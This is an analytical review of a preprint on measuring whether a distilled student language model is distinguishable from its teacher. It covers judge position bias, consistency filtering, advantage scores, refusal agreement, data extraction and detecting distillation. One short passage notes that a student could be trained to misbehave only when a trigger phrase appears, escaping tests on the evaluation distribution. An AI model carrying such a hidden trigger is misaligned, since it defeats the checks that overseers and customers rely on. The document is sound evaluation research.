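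Hasan showed the judge each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs where the judge picked the same answer both times. Coverage is the share of pairs kept.

| Student | Coverage | Accuracy on kept pairs | Advantage on kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.158 |
| Qwen, distilled | 0.534 | 0.581 | 0.081 |

Hasan concludes that distillation cut the judge's advantage by about 49%.

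The judge's advantage against the base student was largest on technical questions, summaries, perturbed prompts, style and format, and safety-boundary prompts. After distillation, its advantage fell in most categories. The largest remaining advantages were on style and format, perturbed prompts, technical questions and coding, while those on summaries, safety-boundary prompts, ambiguous prompts and general questions were close to zero.

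This pattern is plausible, since formatting habits are easy to see side by side, but the samples are small. Hasan doesn't give the number of pairs. Even if the judge saw all 1,000 held-out prompts, only about 60 were perturbed, and at the average coverage about 32 of those pairs survived the filter. A judge that guessed on 32 pairs would show an average advantage of 0.07, because advantage is an absolute value. For style and format, with about 64 surviving pairs, it would be 0.05.

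### Position bias in model judges

Hasan used both orders because many language models, when comparing two texts, favour one position, either first or last. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this position bias in 21 judges as the distance between one position's win rate and 1/2. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and tended to be largest in small, cheap models.

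Repeating the same question does not detect position bias, because a judge that always prefers the same position gives the same verdict each time. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 in the same study for this reason. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tests judges of edited images, one judge, qwen3.5, reversed 10.5% of its verdicts when it received an identical question and 60.9% when the two images were swapped.

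Hasan's judge was inconsistent on 35.6% of pairs with the base student and 46.6% with the distilled one. Recent large models are more consistent. In *CodeHOI* (2026), swapping the order changed between 11.7% and 20.0% of the verdicts of four current Claude and GPT judges on a visual task. Llama3-8B-Instruct, which is more closely related to Hasan's judge, was inconsistent on 76.2% of pairs in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). The tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

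A fixed correction would not work, because the direction of the bias varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second text both times in 87% of the comparisons where order affected its verdict. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found that the direction can also depend on the material. When order affected Ministral-3-3B's verdict, it picked the first text 89% of the time when judging which school text was easier to read, but the second 98% of the time when judging student essays.

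Brocai and Becker's main finding helps explain why coverage fell after distillation. They sorted pairs of texts by how far apart human raters had placed them, and every judge was less consistent on close pairs than on distant ones. For Ministral-3-3B on the school texts, consistency was 70% on the closest quarter and 92% on the most distant quarter. Brocai and Becker interpret a reversed verdict as something like a tie. If Hasan's judge behaves the same way, the lower coverage is a sign that the distilled student's answers look more like the teacher's.

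A judge that tosses a coin for every verdict agrees with itself on half the pairs, so a coverage of 0.534 is not much better than chance. One half is the wrong baseline if the judge may also declare a tie (*mimeo*, 2026). A judge that always chooses the answer in the same position has a coverage of zero.

### What the consistency filter does to the advantage

The filter removes the pairs on which the judge has no usable opinion. When the judge contradicts itself, it has chosen the same position in both orders, which is how *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) defines an inconsistent pair. The teacher's answer is in that position in exactly one of the two orders, so the judge is right once and wrong once. With coverage $c$ and accuracy $a$ on the kept pairs, its success rate over all pairs is

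$$c\,a + (1-c)\,\tfrac12 = \tfrac12 + c\left(a - \tfrac12\right).$$

The advantage over all pairs is therefore the coverage multiplied by the filtered advantage. Hasan does not make this calculation. Applied to the published figures, and scaled to 1,000 pairs, it gives:

| Student | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Right in one order | Advantage over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
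| Qwen, base | 424 | 220 | 356 | 0.102 |
| Qwen, distilled | 310 | 224 | 466 | 0.043 |

Measured this way, distillation cut the judge's advantage by about 57% rather than 49%. The number of pairs the judge got wrong in both orders hardly changed. On net, distillation turned about 110 pairs that the judge had identified correctly into pairs where its verdict depended on the order. The filter discards those pairs, so it leaves out part of the improvement.

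The unfiltered figures are also the right ones for the game, because the adversary has to answer every time. It could run the judge in both orders and guess at random when the verdicts conflict. It would then win 60.2% of games against the base student and 54.3% against the distilled one, the same rates as if it had run the judge once in a random order.

Keeping only the verdicts that agree in both orders raises measured accuracy even for a judge without position bias. Suppose a judge is right 54.3% of the time, with independent errors in the two orders. It is right in both with probability $0.543^2 \approx 0.295$ and wrong in both with probability $0.457^2 \approx 0.209$, so its coverage is 0.504 and its filtered accuracy is 0.585. The published figures for the distilled student are close to these, at 0.534 and 0.581, so on those answers Hasan's judge did little better than this hypothetical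 judge, whose unfiltered accuracy is only slightly above chance.

Other evaluators avoid the problem by keeping all pairs in the denominator. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a test of judges that compare recordings, reports the share of all pairs on which the judge is both consistent and correct. Hasan's judge would score 0.424 and 0.310 on that measure, compared with 0.25 for a judge that tossed a coin each time. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead averages the judge's probabilities over the two orders. Averaging significantly improved accuracy for only one of 18 judges after correction for multiple tests, so the paper treats it as protection against order effects rather than a way to improve accuracy.

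One judge in that study appeared to lose accuracy because of invalid replies. On 67 pairs, it was right in one order but gave no usable verdict in the other. The formula above assumes that Hasan's judge always named one of the two answers, and the preprint doesn't describe how other replies were handled. A three-billion-weight model may well have given such replies on some pairs, and the unfiltered advantages would then need correcting.

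If there were 1,000 pairs and all the replies were valid, the 95% margins on the unfiltered advantages are about ±0.02. In that case, the judge's advantage against the distilled student is small but probably real.

### Adversaries that may answer "don't know"

Hasan's filter in effect lets the judge abstain. Cryptographers have a way to score such adversaries, which Daniele Micciancio and Michael Walter proposed in 2018. Their adversary outputs 0, 1 or a symbol for "don't know". Micciancio and Schultz-Wu (2024), in *Bit Security*, write its advantage as

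$$\frac{(\beta - \bar\beta)^2}{\beta + \bar\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the probability of a correct answer and $\bar\beta$ that of a wrong one. Since $\beta + \bar\beta$ is the coverage $c$, and $\beta - \bar\beta$ is $c(2a-1)$, the formula simplifies to

$$c\,(2a - 1)^2.$$

This is $0.644 \times 0.316^2 \approx 0.064$ for the base student and $0.534 \times 0.162^2 \approx 0.014$ for the distilled student. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and an adversary that always answers and is right 60% of the time scores 0.04.

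Squaring an adversary's lead over chance makes its score reflect how much repetition it needs. Halving the lead quadruples the samples needed and divides the score by four. Shun Watanabe and Kenji Yasunaga defined security by the total work of running an adversary on fresh samples until the hidden bit is almost certain, and Micciancio and Schultz-Wu prove that this definition is equivalent to the 2018 one up to a constant factor.

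Suppose a customer has two unlabelled chatbots, one the teacher and the other the student. The customer sends both the same prompts, runs the judge on each pair of answers in both orders, and counts only the consistent verdicts. If the pairs are independent, the customer needs about 40 pairs to identify the teacher with 95% confidence when the other chatbot is the base student, and about 190 when it is the distilled student. The ratio of 190 to 40 is close to that of 0.064 to 0.014.

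With a coin toss for every conflicting pair instead of an abstention, the customer would need about 63 and 360 pairs. A coin toss is right half the time, so it adds noise to the count without shifting the average. Abstaining saves prompts but no computation here, because the judge runs twice on every pair. That takes 80 and 380 runs, compared with 63 and 360 if the judge ran once per pair in a random order.

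The 2018 formula also gives a sensible score to an adversary that rarely answers. A judge that answers on one pair in a hundred, always correctly, has a filtered advantage of 0.5, the maximum, but an advantage over all pairs of only 0.005. The formula gives it 0.01. A judge that always answers and is right 50.5% of the time has the same advantage over all pairs but scores only 0.0001. The first judge should score higher because it needs far fewer prompts to tell the teacher from the student reliably.

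Micciancio and Schultz-Wu show that, for an adversary that knows both distributions, the best rule for when to abstain depends only on how many times more likely the text is under one distribution than under the other. The adversary abstains when this ratio is below a threshold, which is never more than 3. Hasan's filter is a cruder rule, because a judge can be consistent for bad reasons and can be inconsistent on a pair that contains good evidence.

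Some cryptographers dislike giving abstention a special role. In *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage*, Lee questions why "don't know" should not count as a failure, and why it should affect the score in this particular way. Lee instead measures the work needed to convince an observer, who sees only wins and losses, that the adversary does better than one that ignores everything it receives. On that measure, conflicting pairs count as coin tosses, and the distilled student is five to six times as hard to tell from its teacher as the base student is, for the same computation per game.

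The 2018 score falls by 78% after distillation, while the ordinary advantage over all pairs falls by 57%. The larger drop is mostly due to the squaring, so a percentage reduction means little without the scale it was measured on.

### How the trained discriminators would do in the same game

Hasan's discriminators can also be used in the pairwise game, by scoring both answers and picking the lower-scoring one as the teacher's. The AUC is by definition the success rate of this strategy on a random teacher answer and a random student answer.

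On the distilled Qwen student, DistilBERT's AUC was 0.658, an advantage of 0.158. The Llama judge's success rate was 0.543 over all pairs and 0.581 after filtering. Even RoBERTa did better than the judge, with an AUC of 0.594. The gap between DistilBERT and the judge was wider on the base student, where DistilBERT's AUC was 0.868 and the judge's success rate over all pairs was 0.602.

The comparison is flawed because an AUC compares every student answer with every teacher answer, and nearly all of those pairs answer different prompts, whereas the judge always sees two answers to the same prompt. DistilBERT might do better on matched pairs. For example, if it gives all answers about code a high score, this bias adds errors when it compares code with a poem, but cancels out when both answers are code.

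It might also do worse. Suppose the teacher's answers to three prompts score 1, 2 and 3, and the student's answers to the same prompts score 10, 1.5 and 2.5. The student's answer scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.67. But it scores higher in only one of the three pairs where both answers are to the same prompt.

DistilBERT's one-answer accuracy of 0.598 for the distilled student avoids this difficulty. By the conversion at the start of this section, choosing by its labels alone, with a coin toss when both answers get the same label, would win 59.8% of matched pairs. That advantage of 0.098 is larger than the judge's 0.043, but the difference could be sampling error if DistilBERT's margin of error is as large as 0.05, as it would be with 400 test answers. For the base student, DistilBERT's advantage is 0.278 and the judge's is 0.102, a difference well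 outside any sampling error.

The pairwise class is stronger because its adversaries may see both answers, but this judge had apparently never seen a labelled answer from either model. DistilBERT had trained on hundreds or more, which helped more than seeing both answers. An adversary with both advantages could do much better. Ma and colleagues trained a discriminator on pairs from a different teacher and student, and it scored the teacher's answer higher 89.4% of the time. Hasan could approximate such an adversary without training anything new by comparing DistilBERT's existing scores for the two answers to each held-out prompt.

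## What a small advantage guarantees, and what it leaves open

The published tests don't bound how well a better adversary could do against Hasan's students. But suppose an evaluator knew that no adversary in a class $\mathbb{A}(q,t)$ has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. That bound would guarantee a lot to a firm that replaces the teacher with the student.

An adversary that says "student" whenever an answer passes some yes-or-no test, such as whether it refuses the request, has an advantage of half the difference between the two models' pass rates, $r_S$ and $r_T$, so

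$$|r_S - r_T| \le 2\varepsilon.$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, refusal rates may differ by up to ten percentage points, so if the teacher refuses 20% of prompts, the student may refuse anywhere from 10% to 30%. The guarantee also holds only for tests that some adversary in the class can run. If the class contains only small text classifiers, the guarantee doesn't cover a test that requires a doctor's judgement.

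The same bound applies to average scores between 0 and 1, such as marks for helpfulness. An adversary can compute the score and say "student" with that probability. The rate at which it says "student" for each model is then that model's average score, so the two averages differ by at most $2\varepsilon$.

The guarantee also applies to whole tasks. Suppose a program fixes software bugs by sending a model up to 30 prompts, and a set of tests checks whether the fix works. The program and the tests together form an adversary that outputs "student" when the fix works. If the program succeeds 70% of the time with the teacher and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, it will succeed at least 60% of the time with the student. For this guarantee to hold, the class of adversaries must allow 30 prompts, enough computation to run the program, and prompts that depend on earlier answers.

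### Large differences in small categories

These rates are averages over the prompt distribution $P$, and a small average difference can conceal a large one in a single category. Let the category make up a fraction $w$ of all prompts, and let the two models' refusal rates within it differ by $d$. An adversary that says "student" only when the prompt belongs to the category and the answer refuses has rates that differ by $wd$. The guarantee therefore gives only

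$$d \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{w}.$$

Safety-boundary prompts make up 12% of Hasan's suite. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 for the whole suite, the student's and teacher's refusal rates on those prompts could differ by up to 83 percentage points. For the robustness perturbations, which make up 6%, the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the difference at all.

The guarantee also limits the difference between the teacher's and student's rates of a behaviour, but not the ratio. If a teacher gives dangerous instructions in one answer out of 1,000, its student could do so in 101 out of 1,000 and still meet the guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Differential privacy handles rare events better because its main term limits the ratio.

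Developers can avoid the problem with categories by making a separate claim for each category that matters. If $P$ contains only safety-boundary prompts, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 limits the difference in refusal rates on them to ten percentage points. Testing such a claim takes more prompts than Hasan held out. The held-out set has about 120 safety-boundary prompts, and 240 answers give a margin of error of about 0.06 on a discriminator's accuracy, which is larger than the $\varepsilon$ being tested.

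### Policy-level indistinguishability

A firm may not mind if its student words answers differently from the teacher, as long as it refuses and warns in the same cases. Hasan therefore defines a second game, in which a policy evaluator $\pi$ reduces each prompt and answer to a label. The label may record whether the answer refuses, contains a medical caution, reveals private information or follows a required format. The challenger tosses a coin as before, but the adversary sees only the prompt and the label, $(x, \pi(x, T(x)))$ or $(x, \pi(x, S(x)))$. The adversary's policy-level advantage is again the distance between its success rate and 1/2.

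If an adversary that reads the full answer has enough budget to compute the label itself, the best policy-level advantage can't exceed the best full-answer advantage. The policy-level advantage can be far smaller, for example when a student words every answer differently from its teacher but makes the same decisions.

Hasan also defines a policy disagreement rate, the probability that the two models receive different labels on the same prompt:

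$$\mathcal{E}_P^{\pi}(T,S) = \Pr_{x \sim P}\big[\pi(x, T(x)) \ne \pi(x, S(x))\big].$$

This measures something else, as three invented pairs of models show:

| Teacher and student | Disagreement | Advantage if the adversary knows only overall refusal rates | Advantage if it has a copy of the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse each prompt at random half the time | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Each always refuses its own fixed half of the prompts, and the halves are unrelated | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
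| The teacher always refuses a fixed 12% of prompts and the student none | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The first two models are identical, so no adversary can tell them apart, but they disagree on half of all prompts because they toss separate coins. The second pair also disagrees on half of all prompts, but each model treats a given prompt the same way every time. An adversary that can't predict which prompts each model refuses sees both refuse half the time, so its advantage is zero. Even so, a firm that had checked the teacher's decisions prompt by prompt could not rely on those checks for this student.

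A low disagreement rate does limit the advantage. An adversary that sees only prompts and labels can behave differently towards the two models only when the labels differ, so with one random prompt

$$\mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{policy}} \le \tfrac12\,\mathcal{E}_P^{\pi}(T,S).$$

This inequality, which is not in Hasan's preprint, holds for every adversary, however much it knows or computes.

### Refusal agreement in the Qwen student

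Hasan reports refusal agreement, which is one minus the disagreement rate, for eleven versions of the distilled Qwen student that differ in the number of training prompts and how Hasan chose them. Agreement ranged from 0.858 to 0.879. For students trained on randomly sampled prompts, it was 0.861 with 500 prompts, 0.878 with 1,000, 0.864 with 2,000 and 0.876 with 4,000. Each value has a margin of error of about 0.02. Similarity to the teacher rose steadily as the number of prompts increased, but refusal agreement hardly changed.

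According to the preprint, refusal agreement is a measure for safety-boundary prompts. But the published values are all whole numbers of thousandths, and none is possible with only the 120 safety-boundary prompts, so Hasan evidently computed them on all 1,000 held-out prompts, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose the teacher refused all 120 safety-boundary prompts and nothing else, and the student refused nothing. Their refusal agreement would be 0.880, higher than any value Hasan reports.

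The real student is probably much better than that. Hasan describes it as usually cautious on safety-boundary prompts, though it qualifies its answers less consistently than the teacher. He concludes that refusal and safety behaviour transfer less reliably than meaning. The preprint gives no refusal-agreement figure for the base student, so it isn't clear whether distillation helped. It also gives no policy-level advantage, and no figures for agreement on cautions, privacy warnings or professional advice.

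The inequality above partly fills this gap. The student trained on 4,000 random prompts disagreed with its teacher on 12.4% of prompts, so no adversary that sees one random prompt and a refusal label can have an advantage above about 0.06, or 0.07 if we allow for sampling error. DistilBERT, which saw the full text, had an advantage of 0.098. Unless sampling error inflated that figure, DistilBERT must have used cues other than refusals.

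Hasan also checked whether the student used bullet points when the teacher did. With 1,000 training prompts, agreement was 0.942 with random sampling and 0.971 with a method that chose the prompts with the most disagreement in each category. Hasan calls this a localised gain. Both values correspond to a test on 69 prompts, where the gain would be two answers.

### Rare behaviour and unfamiliar prompts

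A student may behave badly so rarely that no realistic test would reveal it. Suppose it gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000, and the teacher never does. The chance that at least one such prompt turns up among $n$ random ones is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n,$$

which is under 10% for 1,000 prompts. Raising it to 95% takes about 30,000. Even then, a discriminator could hardly learn to recognise the behaviour from one or two examples. A service that handles a million prompts a day would meanwhile give about 100 dangerous answers daily.

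The guarantee can also weaken or disappear when customers send different prompts from those in $P$. If no prompt is more than $k$ times as common among customers as it is in $P$, the rates at which the two models pass a test on customers' prompts differ by at most $2k\varepsilon$. For this bound to hold, the class must also include adversaries that run the test on only some of the prompts and otherwise output "teacher". The bound generalises the one for categories, where $k$ is $1/w$. When customers send prompts that $P$ never produces, no value of $k$ is large enough, and the student could do anything on them.

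Someone could exploit this, for example by training a student to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Cryptographic techniques can in principle prevent any efficient adversary from finding such a difference by querying the model.

### Indistinguishability and the extraction of training data

A student that nobody can tell from its teacher shares its teacher's faults. If the teacher recites someone's private email in 30% of its answers to a certain prompt, a perfect copy does the same, and the adversary's advantage in telling them apart is zero.

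In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) similarly argue that a model can reveal its training data even if it satisfies differential privacy or withstands attacks that guess whether a text was in that data. Developers often treat either property as a sign that the model won't reveal the data.

The games they analyse differ from Hasan's. In the game behind differential privacy, the hidden bit determines which of two records goes into the training data, whereas in Hasan's it determines which of two finished models answers. A low advantage in the privacy game thus means that one record made little difference to the model. The privacy results therefore don't transfer directly to Hasan's game, but in both games the advantage measures a difference, while the risk of extraction depends on an absolute probability.

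Let $p_0$ be the probability of producing a text without access to the trained model, and $p_1$ the probability with it. The privacy games measure the gain,

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0},$$

while extraction depends on $p_1$ alone. For a famous poem, $p_0$ might be 0.50 and $p_1$ 0.52. The gain is only 0.04, but a user can obtain the poem in about every second attempt. For an obscure email, $p_0$ might be one in a billion and $p_1$ one in a million. Training has made the email a thousand times more likely to appear, which may be strong evidence that it was in the training data, but extracting it would take about a million attempts.

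To prove their claim, Liu and colleagues compare the limits that differential privacy places on the two risks. With $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}} = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the adversary's advantage is at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a text with a $p_0$ of 0.5 may still appear with a probability of up to 0.525. Whenever $p_0$ is above 1/3, the limit on extraction is higher than the limit on the advantage, however strict the privacy setting.

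A higher limit on a risk doesn't show that the risk itself is higher, but a simpler example does establish the point. If a model always recites a certain poem, with or without one particular copy in its training data, an adversary can't tell from the recitation whether that copy was there, but anyone can extract the poem.

Liu and colleagues also tested real models and found that some texts were easy to extract from a model even though they were not in its training data. When they trained GPT-2 on company emails with differential privacy, fewer passages were extractable, but stricter settings brought only limited further gains, especially for short passages.

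They propose measuring extraction directly. A model is $(l,b)$-inextractable if it takes at least $2^b$ independent attempts on average to extract any protected passage of at least $l$ tokens. If the best single attempt at the easiest passage succeeds with probability $p^*$, then

$$b = -\log_2 p^*.$$

A model that recites a protected passage every time has a $b$ of 0, and a $b$ of 20 means about a million attempts.

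To estimate $p^*$, they give the model the text that precedes a passage and note where each correct next token ranks among the model's predictions. A token at rank $r$ can't have a probability above $1/r$, because $r - 1$ other tokens are at least as likely. This remains true if the attacker changes the temperature or restricts the model to its most probable tokens, so multiplying $1/r$ across the passage gives an upper bound on the passage's probability. If the correct token ranks first at 45 positions and second at 5, the bound is $1/2^5$, which corresponds to 32 attempts and a $b$ of 5.

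A bound on the advantage gives much weaker protection. If the adversary may choose its prompt, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, and the teacher never recites a certain passage, the student could still recite it in one attempt out of ten, a $b$ of only about 3.3. A developer worried about extraction has to test the student for it separately, and test the teacher too if the student is meant to be safer than the teacher.

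### Closeness and origin

Developers who accuse competitors of distillation need evidence of where a model came from, and closeness alone can't provide it. A stolen copy of the teacher's weights would be indistinguishable from the teacher, although no distillation took place. Conversely, Hasan's Qwen student learned from its teacher's answers, yet DistilBERT could often tell the two apart.

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, treat detecting distillation as a task of its own. Their auditor has the suspected student's weights but can only query the teacher. Rawat and colleagues also look for evidence of origin, by comparing how well the student and an earlier version of it predict a candidate teacher's answers. Their result depends on how the student has changed, while a distinguishing advantage depends on how far the student still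 is from the teacher.

A student can be traced to its teacher after very little training. Rawat and colleagues repeated the test while a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights was learning from each of three teachers. After 32 training answers, the test identified the right teacher in all three cases. By then the model had been updated only twice, and the first update had almost no effect. They didn't measure how distinguishable the models were at that stage, but one small update is unlikely to have made the student behave much like a teacher at least several times its size.

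The method also worked on seven published models known to have learned from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It chose R1 from ten candidates for all seven. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the method failed for all of them. An outside auditor may therefore be unable to test for a teacher whose developer hides its reasoning.

Choosing the likeliest teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether any of them was the teacher. For that decision, Rawat and colleagues take the two candidates with the highest average scores and compute the margin between them,

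$$\delta = \bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_2.$$

They report distillation only if the margin is significantly above a threshold on two separate sets of prompts and both sets identify the same teacher. To count false alarms, they removed the true teacher from the list and checked whether the test identified another model as the teacher.

| True teacher | Students detected | False alarms when the threshold was set using other students of this teacher | False alarms when it was set without any |
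|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The test missed nearly all of Llama's students, probably because Llama doesn't write out its reasoning and so leaves a fainter trace. For the other two teachers, it was reliable only if the auditor already had students of the same teacher to set the threshold with, and in a real dispute the auditor may have none. On the seven published models, with thresholds set on the other students of R1, the test detected six and raised no false alarms.

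Unusual instructions can also make the teacher harder to identify. When Rawat and colleagues trained four students on answers Llama gave in a special format, the method identified the teacher of only two. Showing the candidate teachers a few of the student's own answers raised this to three. Rawat and colleagues leave open what happens when one model writes the training answers and another rewords them. The method also needs a suitable earlier version of the student, and they describe their results on models of unknown origin as preliminary. One of the six authors works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and has accused competitors of distilling its models.

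### The case for bounded claims

A guarantee can be useful even if it omits rare behaviour, unfamiliar prompts, extraction and origin. A similarity score has the same gaps but doesn't show them. The distilled Qwen student's mean cosine of 0.862 also depends on the prompts, the temperature and the encoder that produced the vectors, yet people can quote it without mentioning any of these. A claim of $(\varepsilon, q, t, \mathbb{A})$-behavioural indistinguishability, by contrast, is meaningless until its author has specified the adversaries and their limits.

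Others can also refute such a claim. If a developer claims that no classifier trained on 1,000 labelled answers from each model has an advantage above 0.05, anyone who trains one with a true advantage of 0.10 has shown that the claim is false. Nobody can refute a cosine of 0.862 this way, because it is not a prediction about what others will find.

In an earlier paper, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), Hasan argues that no fixed formal method can certify every case in which an AI system complies with a policy, and that developers should therefore provide evidence for particular cases. The preprint on distillation cites this paper to support stating safety claims relative to explicit models, evaluators and assumptions. The earlier argument concerns formal proofs, so it has little direct bearing on guessing games.

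The conditions protect readers only if they accompany the result. If a developer advertises a student simply as "indistinguishable from its teacher", customers cannot tell whether the claim covers the prompts they intend to send.
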